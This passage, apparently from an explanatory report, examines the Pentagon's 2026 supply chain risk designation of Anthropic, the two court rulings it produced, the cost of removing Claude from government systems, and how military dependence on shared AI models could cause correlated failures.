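| Supply chain risk review | Whether somebody could use a supplier's product to harm the system | Only if reviewers also count the systems that depend on the supplier |
| Continuity planning | How a unit would work without the system | Only if units compare their plans or rehearse the same loss together |

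An authorisation to operate is a senior official's formal decision to accept the risk of running a system. The Pentagon's agents have this authorisation for Impact Level 5, which allows sensitive but unclassified work. Officials could hardly have examined each agent, since 103,000 agents in five weeks is about 4,000 per working day. Approving common security limits for all of them is more practical, but a mistake in those limits could affect every agent.

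Cloud companies and the Pentagon retest Claude whenever the model changes, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. They give each new version prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with those of people and with model baselines. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation.

Continuity plans, like firms' exit plans, may fail when many units use them at once. If 40 supply units each planned to borrow two clerks from the same pool of ten, the pool could help only five of them.

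### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is an unusually detailed example of a supply chain risk review. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms had always prohibited military use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

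On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to declare it essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to comply, but Anthropic refused.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even for unrelated work. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that wider ban.

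Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, saw a contradiction between calling Anthropic essential and calling it a threat. That contradiction is strong evidence against a real fear of sabotage, since nobody would compel a suspected saboteur to supply the military. In terms of dependence, though, a supplier can be both essential and a threat, because its refusal matters most when the customer cannot easily do without it.

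### Is a supplier's influence itself a risk?

The government set out its case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that an AI model is a black box that its developer can change, so a developer that disagreed with a military operation might alter or disable the model. He treated Anthropic's restrictions as an attempt to gain a veto over operations.

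Michael cited two events as support. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

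If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the exception procedure was a point of failure even if Anthropic always agreed, because an operation would have to wait if nobody answered the telephone. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the January use.

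Anthropic's main answer was that once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The usage policy is only a contract, with no technical means of enforcement. A new version of Claude must replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon tests it first.

This answer largely resolves the concern about a sudden shutdown. The commercial customers who lost Fable 5 in June were in a weaker position, because Anthropic controlled the service they used. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future versions.

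That narrower argument is harder to dismiss. A military can keep control of its model by refusing every update, but it then falls behind. If it accepts updates, it has to trust the developer or its own tests. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that AI three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

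The argument also applies to every other developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model, and relied instead on its loss of trust in Anthropic. If the Pentagon replaced Claude, it would no longer be bound by Anthropic's terms, but it would still depend on a model that somebody else trains and that it cannot fully inspect.

### Two laws and two rulings

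Hegseth had used two laws with similar purposes but different definitions, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
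| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely in retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Less drastic measures | The Pentagon had not properly considered them | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, two votes to one |

Lin read section 3252 as a defence against covert sabotage. On that reading, a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. In Washington, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao held that section 4713 requires no bad motive. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the decision.

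On this reading, training Claude to behave in a certain way can count as manipulation. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the legal test concerned what the company did, not why. It added that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that stayed "trapped in amber".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. If she is right, the threat of exclusion could make suppliers less willing to tell the Pentagon when a model is unsafe for a task.

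The two courts applied different laws, so their outcomes conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. The courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Lin relied on Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and "ideology", while the appeals court pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy and acted only when negotiations failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's passage.

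On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear the case in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Meanwhile, the section 4713 exclusion stands. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

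### How good was the assessment?

Whichever court was right about the law, the review was a weak way to assess dependence. The Pentagon's files from before March contain no supply chain concern about Anthropic, even from the 18-month vetting. Michael's memo is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

Michael had a conflict of interest because he assessed the risk from Anthropic while negotiating its contract. Two days after writing that the company was an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said his office had taken over such work for AI because of its expertise.

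The review also focused on what Anthropic might do and largely left out which work would stop without Claude. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's uses of Claude. But that examination would have shown which work depended on Claude, and the Pentagon needed to know this whether it planned to keep Claude or remove it.

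### The cost of removing Claude

The Pentagon does not appear to have published an estimate of the money and time needed to replace Claude, or of any capability lost in doing so. It ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which suggests that officials expected some replacements to take months. Trump threatened Anthropic with legal consequences if it did not help during the transition, so the government still needed the company's cooperation to stop using its products.

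Civilian agencies moved faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These agencies may have depended little on Claude, or they may have accepted a loss they did not measure. On 2 March, three days after the order took effect, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

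The clearest interruption was at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. It told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Trade associations for government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", but they had an interest in limiting the government's power to exclude suppliers and gave no total. Lin's injunction suspended the government-wide order on 26 March, so these effects arose over only four weeks.

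There is little direct evidence about lost capability. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". In April, after the designation, news reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. If those reports are right, part of the Pentagon still wanted something Anthropic's rivals did not offer, though the agency may have been testing the model rather than relying on it.

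Contractors also had to find uses of Claude they had not chosen. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, by the law firm Taft, advised them to search for it in other companies' software, including programming assistants.

Even after Claude had been removed from the Pentagon's systems, a flaw it introduced into contractors' software could still reach the Pentagon. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for national security systems.

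### Control without sudden exclusion

People have concluded from the case that a government needs control over suppliers it depends on in a war, and that sudden exclusion can itself cause a correlated failure, as the order against Fable 5 did.

Both are right, and they call for much the same preparation. The Pentagon could negotiate a right to keep running the current version of a model after a contract ends, test each new version itself and keep a second model ready for its most important tasks. It could then reject a supplier's terms without interrupting its work. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules allowed this.

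The government objected that ordinary rules might not cover Claude inside a subcontractor's product. This concern about indirect dependence is reasonable, but the designation didn't resolve it, because someone still had to find those products. In an analysis, Lawfare criticised the designation as unlawful but agreed that the use of Claude raised some real concerns about a supplier's reliability.

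Exclusion also increases the Pentagon's dependence on the remaining developers, who would know that it had fewer places to go.

### Allied practice and secrecy

Like the Pentagon's, the rules NATO and Britain have published for military AI mostly address one system at a time. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, require that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The British Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. Switching a system off is useful only if its users can carry on without it, and checking each system separately would not show how many headquarters planned to use the same fallback.

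Allies also share suppliers with the Pentagon. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, a battlefield information system that the American company Palantir also supplies to the US military. If Palantir had to remove an AI model from its products to satisfy the Pentagon, an ally that used the same product might lose the model too, without any part in the decision. A joint exercise could test this by withdrawing one model from several countries' systems on the same day.

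Secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring most of these risks. The Pentagon has released totals for agents on its unclassified platform, but not how many are in regular use or what share of its work they do. For classified networks, the public does not know which units share a model, how much authority their agents have or how the models performed in tests. A failure there might never become public, so the lack of reported cascading failures in military systems is even weaker evidence of safety than the lack of such reports in civilian ones.

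Secrecy can hide shared dependencies from the military itself. An intelligence unit and a logistics unit might use the same model on separate networks, with neither cleared to know about the other's system. An auditor with access to both networks could count such overlaps and publish how many essential tasks would stop if the most widely used model became unavailable, without revealing which units are affected.
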